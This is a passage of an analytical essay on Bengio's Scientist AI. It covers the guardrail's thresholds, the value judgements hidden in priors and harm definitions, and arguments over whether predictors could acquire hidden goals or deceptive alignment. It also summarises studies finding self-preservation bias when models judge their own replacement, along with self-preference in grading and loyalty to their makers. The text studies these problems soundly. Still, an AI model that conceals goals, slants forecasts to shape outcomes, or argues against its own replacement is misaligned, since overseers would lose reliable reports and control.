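The prediction is 2 percent in both cases, and only the values differ. A predictor that raised its estimate to 6 percent to account for the harm would lead to the wrong decision in the second case, and users could not tell how much of the 6 percent was based on evidence.

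### What the guardrail measures

The actual guardrail applies its threshold α to the increase in the log-odds of harm compared with silence, without calculating expected losses. With α set to 1, it withholds any answer that would multiply the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more. It can therefore reach the opposite decision from a rule based on expected losses, as the next table shows for a loss of 100 from harm and 1 from silence.

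| Risk if silent | Risk if released | Increase in log-odds | Guardrail with α = 1 | Rule based on costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.30 | Withhold | Release |
| 30% | 40% | 0.44 | Release | Withhold |

In the first row, the answer makes the harm ten times as likely but adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the risk. In the second, it adds ten percentage points. To match the rule based on costs, α would have to be about 4.6 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Anyone who sets a single α for all situations is therefore making an implicit value judgement.

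The guardrail's rule makes more sense for disasters that would almost never happen without the system's help. If the harm in the first row cost 10,000 instead of 100, the rule based on costs would also withhold the answer. Bengio and colleagues mostly have such harms in mind, including an AI system escaping human control or helping one group seize a dangerous amount of power.

Many answers that each pass the test can still add up to a large risk. Suppose the risk starts at 1 percent and ten answers each raise the log-odds by 0.4. If the increases add, the risk ends at about 36 percent, although a guardrail with α set to 1 would have allowed every answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold, A_safe, for the total increase in log-odds over the whole period of use. They have not yet worked out how to divide this total among individual answers, but they list fixed limits and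 a running budget as possibilities.

The rule also depends on silence being safe. Douglas points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. In an emergency room, patients could die if a system stayed silent whenever it was unsure. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs a separate analysis wherever silence is itself risky.

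### Value judgements that the division leaves in place

Under Jeffrey's division, people set the threshold, but they also make choices that affect the probability. The most general of these is the choice of prior, which can determine the outcome when data are scarce. Bengio and colleagues want the prior to be "epistemically neutral".

Suppose a low dose of a chemical either causes cancer in 1 percent of rats or is harmless. Researchers give the dose to 50 rats, and none develops cancer. Even if the dose is harmful, the chance of this is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, so the result is only weak evidence of safety.

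| Prior chance that the dose is harmful | Chance after the study | Predicted cancer risk per rat |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 0.13% |
| 50% | 38% | 0.38% |
| 80% | 71% | 0.71% |

A regulator with a break-even risk of 0.5 percent would ban the dose only in the last case. Scientist AI's prior gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions, so it would probably favour the model in which every dose is dangerous, because the other model also has to specify a safe dose. The predictions would then favour caution about chemicals, even though no one had compared the harm from cancer with the cost of regulation.

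Jeffrey saw that the problem might return at this level, noting that Rudolf Carnap, who tried to derive probabilities from logic, had called the choice among methods a practical decision. But a practical decision need not depend on how harmful particular errors would be. Douglas herself accepts that values may have little or no role when nobody can foresee what an error would lead to. Developers who choose one prior for every question are nearly in that situation, since they can't know whether it will overstate or understate most harms. The argument for values is stronger when they can predict the direction of the error.

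Source attribution is one such place. Scientist AI's practice of recording who claimed what would help with the dioxin slides. The dataset could include all three readings and who paid for them, and the predictor could estimate how many tumours there really were, without anyone having to choose one reading as the data. But the developers still decide which records to treat as facts and which as claims. If they label a false claim as a fact, the predictor learns the error as certain, whereas labelling a true measurement as a claim only makes the predictor less sure. The developers consider the first error worse, so they treat doubtful records as claims.

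Someone also has to write the list of harms. Bengio and colleagues call this a normative decision that people should make. They say that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values, but they hope the guardrail can work with a less perfect one. A later section discusses who should write the definition and set the thresholds, which is a question about the developers' own interests.

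Once someone has written the list, the predictor has to interpret it. Suppose the listed harm is "severe psychological harm", and a chatbot's reply has a 0.5 percent chance of putting someone in hospital and a 6 percent chance of causing lasting distress. If the predictor gives the narrow reading a weight of 70 percent and the broad reading 30 percent, its estimate is

0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.15%.

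With a break-even risk of 1 percent, the scaffold would block the reply, although the narrow reading alone would have allowed it. This is why Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to keep more than one reading open. A predictor can predict how people usually use a phrase, which is a factual question. But when groups use it differently, someone has to decide whose usage the rule should follow.

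The predictor's own errors call for a similar decision. If it estimates a risk of 0.8 percent but could be wrong by half a percentage point, a regulator with a break-even risk of 1 percent may want to add a safety margin. Bengio and colleagues recommend such margins, and recommend that the predictor decline to answer when the uncertainty is large. This treats missing a harm as worse than withholding a useful answer. Rudner's point about stopping also applies here, because no amount of computing will make the predictor match its target exactly, so developers have to decide when it is close enough to use.

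These choices don't refute Jeffrey's division, but they limit what it can achieve. Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make, and a written threshold meets that standard better than a pathologist's unstated habit with doubtful slides. The prior and the rules for labelling data don't meet it unless developers publish them with their reasons.

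### The designers' concession

Fornasiere and colleagues want Scientist AI to be a disinterested predictor, but they write that human interests rightly shape science, and they call this partiality "a condition of responsibility". They cite the philosopher Helen Longino and others who hold that researchers become more objective by acknowledging the position they work from. They want the predictor to be disinterested because, in their view, nobody yet knows whether AI can handle such responsibility.

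This brings them closer to Douglas's view than the word "disinterested" suggests. She argues that scientists could ignore the consequences of their errors only if truth always mattered more than anything else, or if someone else took over responsibility for them. She rejects the first condition because society already limits research for ethical reasons. She considers the second impractical for human scientists, partly because policy makers rarely have the expertise to interpret the data themselves.

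The second condition is more realistic for a predictor. An official can't ask a toxicologist to redo an analysis a thousand times, but a scaffold can query a predictor for the cancer risk under each model of dioxin, with and without the disputed slides, and show how much each assumption changes the estimate. This helps only with assumptions that somebody thinks to vary. It also requires people willing to take the responsibility that the predictor doesn't have.

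### Outcomes and errors

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of concern as one. A person can care which outcome occurs, or care how bad each error would be. One pathologist might want regulators to ban dioxin, while another thinks that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Both will call a slide cancerous if the chance of cancer is 5 percent. If better evidence lowers the chance to 0.1 percent, the second pathologist will call the slide harmless, because the expected harm from missing a cancer is now 0.1, compared with about 1 from a false alarm. The first will still want to call it cancerous, because that would support a ban.

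Only the first pathologist has a stake in the answer's consequences. This is close to Douglas's distinction between direct and indirect roles, although the philosopher Kevin Elliott has found it hard to make precise, according to an overview from the University of Notre Dame. In practice, the two pathologists would be hard to tell apart if all the slides were doubtful.

Concern about errors need not favour any outcome. Bengio and colleagues treat confident falsehoods as especially serious. At one level of strictness, a prediction above 95 percent fails if the correct probability is below 90 percent, and a prediction below 5 percent fails if the correct probability is above 10 percent, so the standard is equally strict about false alarms and false reassurance.

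Unequal costs are different if developers build them into the predictor's training. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier has a preference if its developers artificially double the weight on one class of cases. Suppose the true risk of harm is q, and developers multiply the penalty by w in cases where the harm occurs. The answer with the lowest expected penalty is then

wq / (wq + 1 − q).

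For a true risk of 2 percent and a doubled penalty, the predictor scores best by reporting 3.9 percent. The scoring therefore rewards a false answer, even if the predictor's score doesn't depend on what people do with that answer. A user who knows the weight can work back to the 2 percent. Otherwise, the user will count the severity of the harm twice, once in the prediction and once in the threshold.

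If a system's answers can change events, penalizing it only for errors can still give it a reason to prefer some outcomes over others. Suppose a system has to decide whether to raise an alarm about the bank from the earlier example. After each decision, its developers give it a penalty of 100 for missing a failure, 1 for a false alarm and 0 for being right. With no announcement, the bank has a 25 percent risk of failing, so the expected penalty for silence is 25. The expected penalty for an alarm is 0.75 if depositors ignore it, but only 0.02 if it starts a run and raises the risk to 98 percent. The developers wanted the system to be careful about missing failures, but this scoring also gives it a reason to cause them.

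## Whether a predictor can acquire goals that training never rewarded

The alarm system in the last example got its stake from the penalties its developers chose. Consequence-invariant training would rule out such penalties because it never bases reward or selection on the effects of released answers. Sceptics doubt that this is enough, arguing that a network could develop a goal during training that no reward ever favoured. The predictor would then have a stake that appears nowhere in the training code.

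### What past data leave open

A predictor trained on an archive learns only from cases that its own answers did not affect. In the forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes point out that many different rules for answering therefore fit the archive equally well. They call a predictor *consequence-blind* if it chooses answers without considering their effects, and *consequence-aware* if it considers them.

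Such rules can diverge widely, as the bank from the earlier examples shows. But all four rules in the table give the same answer about a bank in the archive, because no prediction can change that bank's risk.

| Rule the network might learn | Archived bank with a 25 percent risk | Live bank |
|---|---|---|
| Report the risk if nobody hears the answer | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Report a number that is still correct once announced | 0.25 | 0.30, 0.60 or 0.98 |
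| Report the number with the best expected score | 0.25 | 0.98 or slightly higher |
| Report whatever gives the best total score over all questions | 0.25 | Depends on the later questions |

Different versions of the last rule can give a predictor opposite incentives. Rubi and Johannes note that a predictor maximising its total accuracy would gain from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one minimising its total error would gain if people stopped asking. A predictor might also aim for its earlier forecasts to prove right. If it had forecast in March that a bank would fail by June, it could use its answer to another question in April to help cause the failure.

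Even a predictor concerned only with the current question might be unsafe. If it treats its own choice as evidence of what its copies will choose, it could accept a worse score now because copies that reason the same way would then help one another. A predictor that ignored all these channels would be ideal, but Rubi and Johannes think such a predictor is "unlikely to arise by default" and do not know how to make it more likely.

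They also give a reason for optimism. To maximise its expected score, a network must first estimate the probabilities and then calculate which report would score best. On the archive, the second step never improves the score, so if training favours simpler rules, it should favour reporting the estimate unchanged.

Scientist AI's training is meant to close part of this gap. Its error measure J is zero only if every answer is correct, including those about the effects of releasing a forecast, so in theory zero error would determine every answer. But developers can calculate the error only on the questions they sample, and a network that answers all of these correctly could still follow a different rule on other questions.

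### Pursuing ends as a way to predict well

A predictor with limited computing power has to decide which parts of a problem to work on and when to stop. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), an early analysis of language models as predictors, gives the example of forecasting what will appear on a web forum tomorrow. A system that tried to model the whole world in equal detail would never finish. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect any competent predictor to contain some machinery that plans how to use its computing power.

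Sceptics see this machinery as the beginning of a goal. Training kept it because it improved accuracy, so if the system later gains new options, such as acquiring more computers or influencing the events it has to predict, it might use those to improve accuracy too. Hubinger and colleagues describe the extreme case as a predictor that treats the rest of the world as part of its own resources and starts to optimise it. They think it would be very difficult to tell such a system from a harmless one by its behaviour.

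A predictor's indifference can be dangerous. It might search for a program that solves a difficult subproblem, then run one with harmful aims. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an AI agent with good values would have a reason to avoid this, but a predictor would not.

A predictor could also acquire goals from the people in its training data. People make long-term plans, so a system that predicts them well must be able to represent planning. Hubinger and colleagues think training might repurpose this ability to guide the model's own answers, especially if developers add reinforcement learning. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that training such a system without human data would be difficult, but that using human data would bring back the problem of a model that can play a malicious character.

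Bengio and colleagues reply that their predictor would learn to explain why somebody wrote a threat rather than learn to write another one. They accept that it would contain models of malicious agents, but say that this is different from being a malicious agent.

Training by small corrections gives another reason to doubt that hidden goals would form. A network would learn to hide a goal gradually, so at first it would sometimes mistake a training question for a real one and distort its answer. The next correction would then weaken whatever had caused the distortion. Sceptics answer that a goal could have no effect on answers, and so not reduce accuracy, until the network was able to recognise real use. But such a goal would not improve accuracy either, so this argument alone gives no more reason to expect a hidden goal than to expect a network that crashes when first put to real use. The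 sceptics' case is stronger if the goal is a by-product of something that training does reward, possibly planning machinery.

Despite their warnings, Hubinger and colleagues considered prediction the easiest goal they knew of to instil safely. They were most worried about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model has some other goal and performs well in training only to get through it. The usual argument for expecting this assumes that the intended goal is complicated. For example, "satisfy human preferences" takes a lot of information to specify, so training might find a simple ulterior goal first. "Predict the data" is about as simple as a goal can be once the network has a model of the world, so the argument is weaker for prediction.

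However, the network must also represent how people collected the data, and Hubinger and colleagues recommend keeping that process simple. Scientist AI's elaborate labelling of facts and claims may reduce this advantage.

### A classifier that becomes a player

Some critics doubt that the difference between predicting and acting lies in the model. Suppose a network estimates the chance that a strong player would win after making each legal move in a chess game. If someone adds a few lines of code that always play the highest-rated move, the combined system is a chess player, although the network has not changed.

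Bengio's 2025 talk illustrates the difficulty with a measure of agency. The harder it would be to reach a result by random choices, the more agency a system shows by reaching it reliably. In Go, if one move in 100 is good and winning takes 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. With the same few lines of code attached, a classifier that identifies the good moves would score as highly on this measure as a trained player.

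Bengio and colleagues accept that a scaffold can make the whole system an agent even if the predictor is not one. The predictor can still be disinterested in an important sense if its answers don't depend on what people will do with them. Suppose someone changes a game-playing program so that it plays the lowest-rated move. An honest classifier would give the same ratings and the program would lose, but a network with the goal of winning would reverse its ratings.

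That distinction helps less when people do what the answer suggests. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who asks how to cure cancer and receives a list of steps that includes building an AI agent. The predictor could list that step without having any goal of creating the agent. The guardrail would have to detect the danger, which it can do only if the predictor states the risk correctly.

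### Knowledge missing from the answers

A model's stated answers may not reflect what it internally represents. Researchers call the task of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*. Hubinger and colleagues explain it with an example that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced in 2021. A camera watches a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the picture can look as if the diamond were still there. The model may represent the theft internally, but its predicted picture doesn't show it.

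Developers could train the model to answer "Is the diamond there?", but they can supply correct answers only for cases they understand. The model could fit those cases equally well by reporting what it represents or by reporting what a person looking at the picture would believe. These two rules give different answers only when the person is wrong, which is when the answer matters most. A model can therefore mislead people without having a stake in the outcome, and a model that does have a stake could hide it in the same cases.

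Hubinger and colleagues looked for ways to use predictors without solving this problem, mainly by having them predict only what people or instruments would observe. Scientist AI can't avoid the problem this way, because its guardrail has to predict whether harm will really occur.

Bengio and colleagues try to make the hidden knowledge explicit. The generator described earlier, which they call the Explainer, proposes possible causes in ordinary language, such as "someone has put a screen in front of the camera". The predictor gives each statement a probability, and the final answer depends on these probabilities. Training penalises inconsistencies among them, so a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should raise the training error.

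They concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a network might hold beliefs that it can't express in words. In the talk, Bengio claims the weaker guarantee that, with enough data and computing power, the predictor does not lie when it is confident, though it may withhold something it knows. A cautious scaffold could then treat "unknown" as unsafe. Since future harm is usually uncertain, Bengio would ask whether its probability lies in a given range, such as 0.90 to 0.95, because that question has a definite answer.

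The guarantee applies only on average across questions. Bengio and colleagues note that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some questions. If this affects one question in 100,000 and the scaffold asks a million a day, the predictor will give about ten overconfident answers a day. Ten random mistakes might do little harm, but a predictor with a goal would make its mistakes where they served that goal.

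### The loss-band theorem

Bengio and colleagues answer the sceptics mainly with a theorem that applies whatever causes the dangerous behaviour. If training reached the Bayesian posterior exactly, a hidden goal could not influence the answers, and safety would depend on whether the guardrail worked when given honest estimates. Real training stops before that point, so the theorem concerns the imperfect predictors that training could produce.

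A predictor counts as *dangerous* if its use behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than the limit A_safe, compared with staying silent throughout. A *loss band* is a group of predictors with similar training error, for example all those with J between 0.10 and 0.11. The theorem uses two quantities:

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at the start, when the networks have random weights.
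- C is a limit on the factor by which training can raise the dangerous share in any band.

Bengio and colleagues prove that at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof is only a few lines long, and an example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose there are three bands and C is 50.

| Training error | Chance that the trained predictor is in this band | Dangerous share at the start | Highest dangerous share after training |
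|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 2 in a billion | 100 in a billion |
| Medium | 30% | 10 in a billion | 500 in a billion |
| Low | 60% | 4 in a billion | 200 in a billion |

The overall chance of a dangerous predictor is at most the average of the last column, weighted by the second:

0.1 × 100 + 0.3 × 500 + 0.6 × 200 = 280 in a billion.

An average can't exceed its largest member, which here is 500 in a billion, or C × R.

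This argument would work for almost any training method. If training raised the dangerous share in every band from one in a billion to one half, C would have to be 500 million, and the theorem would correctly bound the chance of a dangerous predictor at one half. Bengio and colleagues call the result "algebraic" once one grants the limit on C. Any reassurance has to come from separate arguments that C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either directly.

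The sceptics' objections can therefore be stated as claims about these quantities. If pursuing goals is the simplest way to predict well, dangerous predictors could be common among those with low error, which would make R large. If training repurposes planning machinery, C could be large.

Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small. They compare a dangerous predictor to a needle in a haystack, which training could find only with a signal that showed when it was getting closer, and their training rules forbid any direct signal of this kind. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared a feature that training rewards. To check for this, the researchers suggest comparing predictors with similar errors and testing whether the information that guides training, such as the size and direction of the corrections, also predicts which ones are dangerous.

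### Ten thousand errors or one shared cause

The argument for a small R is that serious harm often requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of 100 users who were well at the start. Because the chatbot would have to influence them gradually, the guardrail might need to approve 100 harmful replies for each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is

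0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Even if training multiplied this share by a trillion, it would still be negligible.

The result is very different if all the errors share a single cause. Suppose one predictor in a million has learned a meaning of "harm" that leaves out gradual damage, and this defect produces all 10,000 errors. The dangerous share of predictors is then about one in a million. The table shows how the two calculations diverge as the harm requires more errors.

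| Errors required | Share if all errors are independent | Share if one predictor in a million also has the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | About 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | About 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | About 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 10⁻⁶ |

Beyond the first few errors, requiring more hardly makes the harm less likely. The effect of training also matters again. If C is 1,000, the theorem allows a chance of one in a thousand.

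Bengio and colleagues define R as the actual share of predictors that produce the whole pattern, so their theorem holds even if the errors are not independent. They offer the tiny number only to give a sense of scale, and if the errors have a shared cause, it no longer indicates how large R is. Shared causes are likely in a neural network because it uses many of the same weights for different answers. Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as the section on competing predictors described.

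An appendix to the paper replaces independence with a geometric argument. It treats the differences between a predictor and the posterior as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. In the simplest case, the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. If m of the d dimensions matter for the harm, they contain, on average, m/d of the arrow's squared length. With 10,000 relevant dimensions out of a billion, the average is one part in 100,000, and a share of one half or more is extraordinarily unlikely.

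For the general case, Bengio and colleagues bound the dangerous share of a band after training by

exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ).

Here dΨ measures how rare each harmful pattern is, and N counts the patterns. K₀ allows for an uneven starting distribution, and K allows for any accidental help from training. The bound is tiny if dΨ is much larger than the other terms. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dΨ can become very small if the harmful errors lie in "flat" directions, where predictors can vary a lot with little change in training error.

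A shared defect could easily lie in such a direction. Suppose questions about safety make up 1 percent of the weight in training, and the defect affects one in a thousand of them, lowering the predicted risk from the correct 0.5 to 0. With squared error, it would add only

0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5² = 0.0000025

to the training error. A predictor with this defect could be in the same loss band as one without it.

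Bengio and colleagues argue that a distorted meaning of "harm" would also conflict with paraphrases, contradictions and other related statements in the data, which would raise the error further. The added error makes some defects less likely, but their argument doesn't show how rare the remaining ones are. Their reply is more convincing for a misreading that affects many ordinary questions than for one that appears only in unusual cases.

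Bengio and colleagues also suggest how others could try to refute the claim that R is small. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starts and search for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it. If one predictor in a million were dangerous, testers would need about three million random samples from the band for a 95 percent chance of including even one, and they would still have to recognise it. Random networks almost never have low error, so the low-loss bands, which matter most, are also the hardest to sample. Bengio and colleagues mention methods from statistical physics that might help.

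The argument also doesn't cover disasters that require only one ordinary mistake. For example, a guardrail might cause a disaster by wrongly approving the release of another powerful AI agent just once, so this case belongs in the first row of the table.

### What science does about hidden motives

Scientists can also have motives that nobody else knows about, and most of the safeguards described earlier work without detecting them. Blinding and detailed preregistration limit what researchers can do, whatever their motives. Disclosure, however, depends on researchers knowing their interests and reporting them.

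Researchers can sometimes detect the effects of a motive afterwards. Oostrom could do this for drug trials because she knew who had paid for each one. An auditor looking for a hidden goal in a predictor has no such record and may not know which answers to compare. Outcomes may not help with the guardrail either, because nobody learns whether an action it blocked would have caused a disaster, and evidence that it wrongly allowed an action comes only after the harm is done.

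Making a motive ineffective is therefore an attractive approach for predictors, since it could work even against a goal that nobody had foreseen, but only if the scaffold can withhold the information that goal requires. If the scaffold replaces the names of banks with codes, a predictor whose goal is to ruin one particular bank can't act on it, provided the other data don't identify the bank. But a predictor whose goal is to obtain more computing power for AI systems could understate the risk whenever it was asked about giving them more, and the scaffold couldn't hide that subject without removing the question.

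## What tests on trained models show about disinterest

Researchers can't determine from arguments about training whether a particular network has acquired a stake in its answers, so they also test trained models. So far they have tested toy learners and ordinary language models, none of them trained to be disinterested.

### Learners that could change their own future inputs

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave simple learners a hidden way to make their future task easier and observed which ones used it. In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying at the next step.

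Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. An honest learner then has an expected squared error of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number increases its error on that number by 0.25 but reduces its error on the first by 1, for a total of about 1.25.

Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made their own task easier, because each correction reduced only the current error. Many did so after Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which trains a group of learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happened to make its own task easier scored well, so the procedure copied it. Large groups and frequent copying made the behavior more common.

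The copying step resembles choosing checkpoints by their accuracy after release, which consequence-invariant training forbids. The result supports that ban, at least in a setting where the trick is very easy to find.

Another of their tests shows that limiting a learner to immediate rewards may not be enough. In the test, an agent plays a game in which it loses half a point by cooperating but gains a full point at the next step. The agents learned only from the current reward, so they should never have cooperated. But in three of five runs, an agent trained with Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, without any copying between learners. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that the agent usually repeated its last move, so the reward for having cooperated earlier tended to arrive while it was cooperating again, and the algorithm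 credited the current move.

Their remedy, *context swapping*, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's move goes to another learner. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in both tests, although small groups with copying at every step still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy sooner but also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders more than 60 percent accurate, so good behaviour in a weak model may be poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

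### Models that judge their own replacement

Published experiments on language models have mostly tested judgements, not forecasts that change the event they predict. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) told a model that a company was using it, showed it test scores for itself and a slightly better candidate, and asked whether the company should switch. They then showed the same model the same scores but told it that it was the candidate.

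A disinterested judge should recommend the same system both times. Thirteen of the 23 models favoured whichever system they had been told they were in more than 40 percent of 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 77.7 percent for Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, 61.3 percent for GPT-5.2 Chat and 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random answers can't explain this, because a model answering at random would favour its own system in 25 percent of scenarios and recommend against it in another 25 percent, and Migliarini and colleagues found the second pattern extremely rare.

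Models also compared the two systems as outsiders, and their answers mostly matched those they gave as the candidate. In the most biased models, the answers that differed were those given in the role facing replacement. The bias was strongest when the candidate was only slightly better, which let models cite switching costs that the scenario had not mentioned. It persisted when the system in use was known to produce insecure code, with rates of 31 to 78 percent in six models.

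Attempts to correct the models helped only partly. More reasoning cut the rate for gpt-oss-20b from 69.8 to 37.9 percent. Telling one version of Qwen3-30B to accept replacement cut its rate from 76.6 to 32.1 percent. For the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering, a note that this was an evaluation lowered the rate from 33.2 to 19.7 percent, but its rate varied by about 15 points between runs anyway.

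I doubt that these figures measure a wish to survive. A model that has been told it is a candidate may argue for itself as a job applicant would. A low rate is also ambiguous. When Migliarini and colleagues used real products and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any challenger, including models with worse scores. It may have been deferring to rivals instead of weighing the evidence.

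### Models that grade their own answers

Developers often use language models to grade the output of other models, and sometimes train on the grades. When a model gives its own answers high grades, the grades may be accurate, so to check for bias, researchers look for cases where its own answer is worse.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models judge answers, including their own, to reading questions with known correct answers. The three stronger models were much less accurate when their own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer over another model's in 73 percent of comparisons, but its answer was actually better in only 66 percent.

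Mahbub and Feng then tried to hide who wrote each answer. When they replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, judges recognised their own answers less often and were less likely to prefer them wrongly. But when the judge first rewrote the rival's answer in its own style, self-preference increased. With the differences in style gone, the judge seemed to pick the answer it agreed with, and blinding can't hide which answer that is.

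Much of the measured bias may simply reflect the difficulty of the questions. A judge that answered a question wrongly is probably weak on that question, and may pick the wrong answer whichever model wrote it. To test this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reran four earlier studies, including Mahbub and Feng's. It replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured how much the judge's preference changed.

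| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Reading questions | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading questions | 35.3% | 6.5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | General instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. A smaller bias remained in many of the others.

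*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200. The models then graded one another's selections and their own on a seven-point scale. Without labels, judges graded their own selections an average of 0.003 points higher, after the study adjusted for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar grades.

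Chae and colleagues then labelled selections as the judge's own or another model's, sometimes falsely. All ten judges gave higher grades to selections labelled as their own. The average grade was about 4.9 for these and 4.5 for the others, and the true source made almost no difference.

The bias can also follow an identity that a prompt assigns. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o rated a job candidate who praised GPT above one who praised Gemini, 5.17 to 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it rated the candidate who praised Gemini higher, 5.12 to 5.05. Models favoured their assigned identity in 20 of 24 such tests.

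One line of text would probably not change a lasting goal in the network, so imitation of human loyalty seems a better explanation. Bengio similarly explains reports of models protecting other AI systems from shutdown. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he said this was hard to explain as a way of gaining reward but was a very human thing to do. If he is right, a predictor trained to explain human text instead of continuing it might show less of this bias, but that remains untested.

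### Judgements about a model's maker

Hiding a label is impossible when the question is about the company that built the model. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how models judged controversies about their own makers and about other AI companies. On its measure of partiality, where zero means equal treatment, Grok 4.20 scored 0.183 (95 percent confidence interval 0.161 to 0.205). Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.037 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.031, while Llama 4 Maverick showed no clear partiality.

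*Value Leakage* (2026) includes a test closer to forecasting. Models read a post and estimated the probability that large language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The researchers varied the company tagged on the post. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimates when the company was OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an estimate about 3.9 percent lower when it was Google. GPT-5.5 showed slight partiality about past misconduct but none in this forecast. However, the forecast gave the models little reason to be partial, because it is unclear how a higher estimate would have helped either company.

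Asking models to declare their biases would be easier, but their declarations are poor evidence. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would misbehave in various situations, for example by abandoning a correct answer under pressure. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but their predictions about AI agents in general matched their own behaviour just as well (0.28). Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Disclosure is already a weak safeguard for human researchers, and on this evidence it would be weaker still for language models.

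### How far Scientist AI has been built

No published experiment appears to test consequence-invariant training directly, and LawZero does not plan to demonstrate working products until 2027. The only experimental paper listed on LawZero's research page tested existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models and found that they could easily detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. That result may be relevant to whether models can detect that they are in training, but the paper did not test Scientist AI.

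LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed experiments to test the design's assumptions, but Bengio and colleagues leave most of this testing to future work. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he wants to build the guardrail first and then an agent based on the same principles.

The closest evidence is indirect. Krueger and colleagues showed that selecting models by their results can produce models that aren't disinterested. Joint scoring reduced this problem in Hudson's experiments on small networks, but Scientist AI's rules forbid that method.

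Researchers could run a more direct experiment at low cost by simulating many banks like the one in the earlier example and training two groups of small predictors on the same archive. They would choose checkpoints in one group by error on the archive and in the other by accuracy after release. If the ban works as intended, only the second group's forecasts should drift toward 0.98.

### A swap test for forecasts

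Several of the experiments above keep the evidence the same and change only which side the model is on. A *swap test* would apply the same method to forecasts.

Suppose a predictor is asked for the probability that a company made a profit last quarter, and its data end before the results came out. The quarter is over, so the predictor's answer can't affect the result. In one version of the prompt, a customer will extend the predictor's contract for longer if the probability it gives is higher, and in the other version, if it is lower. Neither rule is evidence about the company's profit, so a disinterested predictor should give the same probability in both versions.

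Suppose the average answer is 0.46 when a high number helps the predictor and 0.40 when a low number does. This gap of 0.06 could be due to chance if answers to the same prompt vary a lot. If their standard deviation is 0.10 and each version of the prompt is run n times, the standard error of the gap is 0.10 × √(2/n).

| Runs of each version | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
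|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 4.2 |

With ten runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18 percent of the time, so the gap should count as noise. With 100 runs, chance would almost never produce a gap this large.

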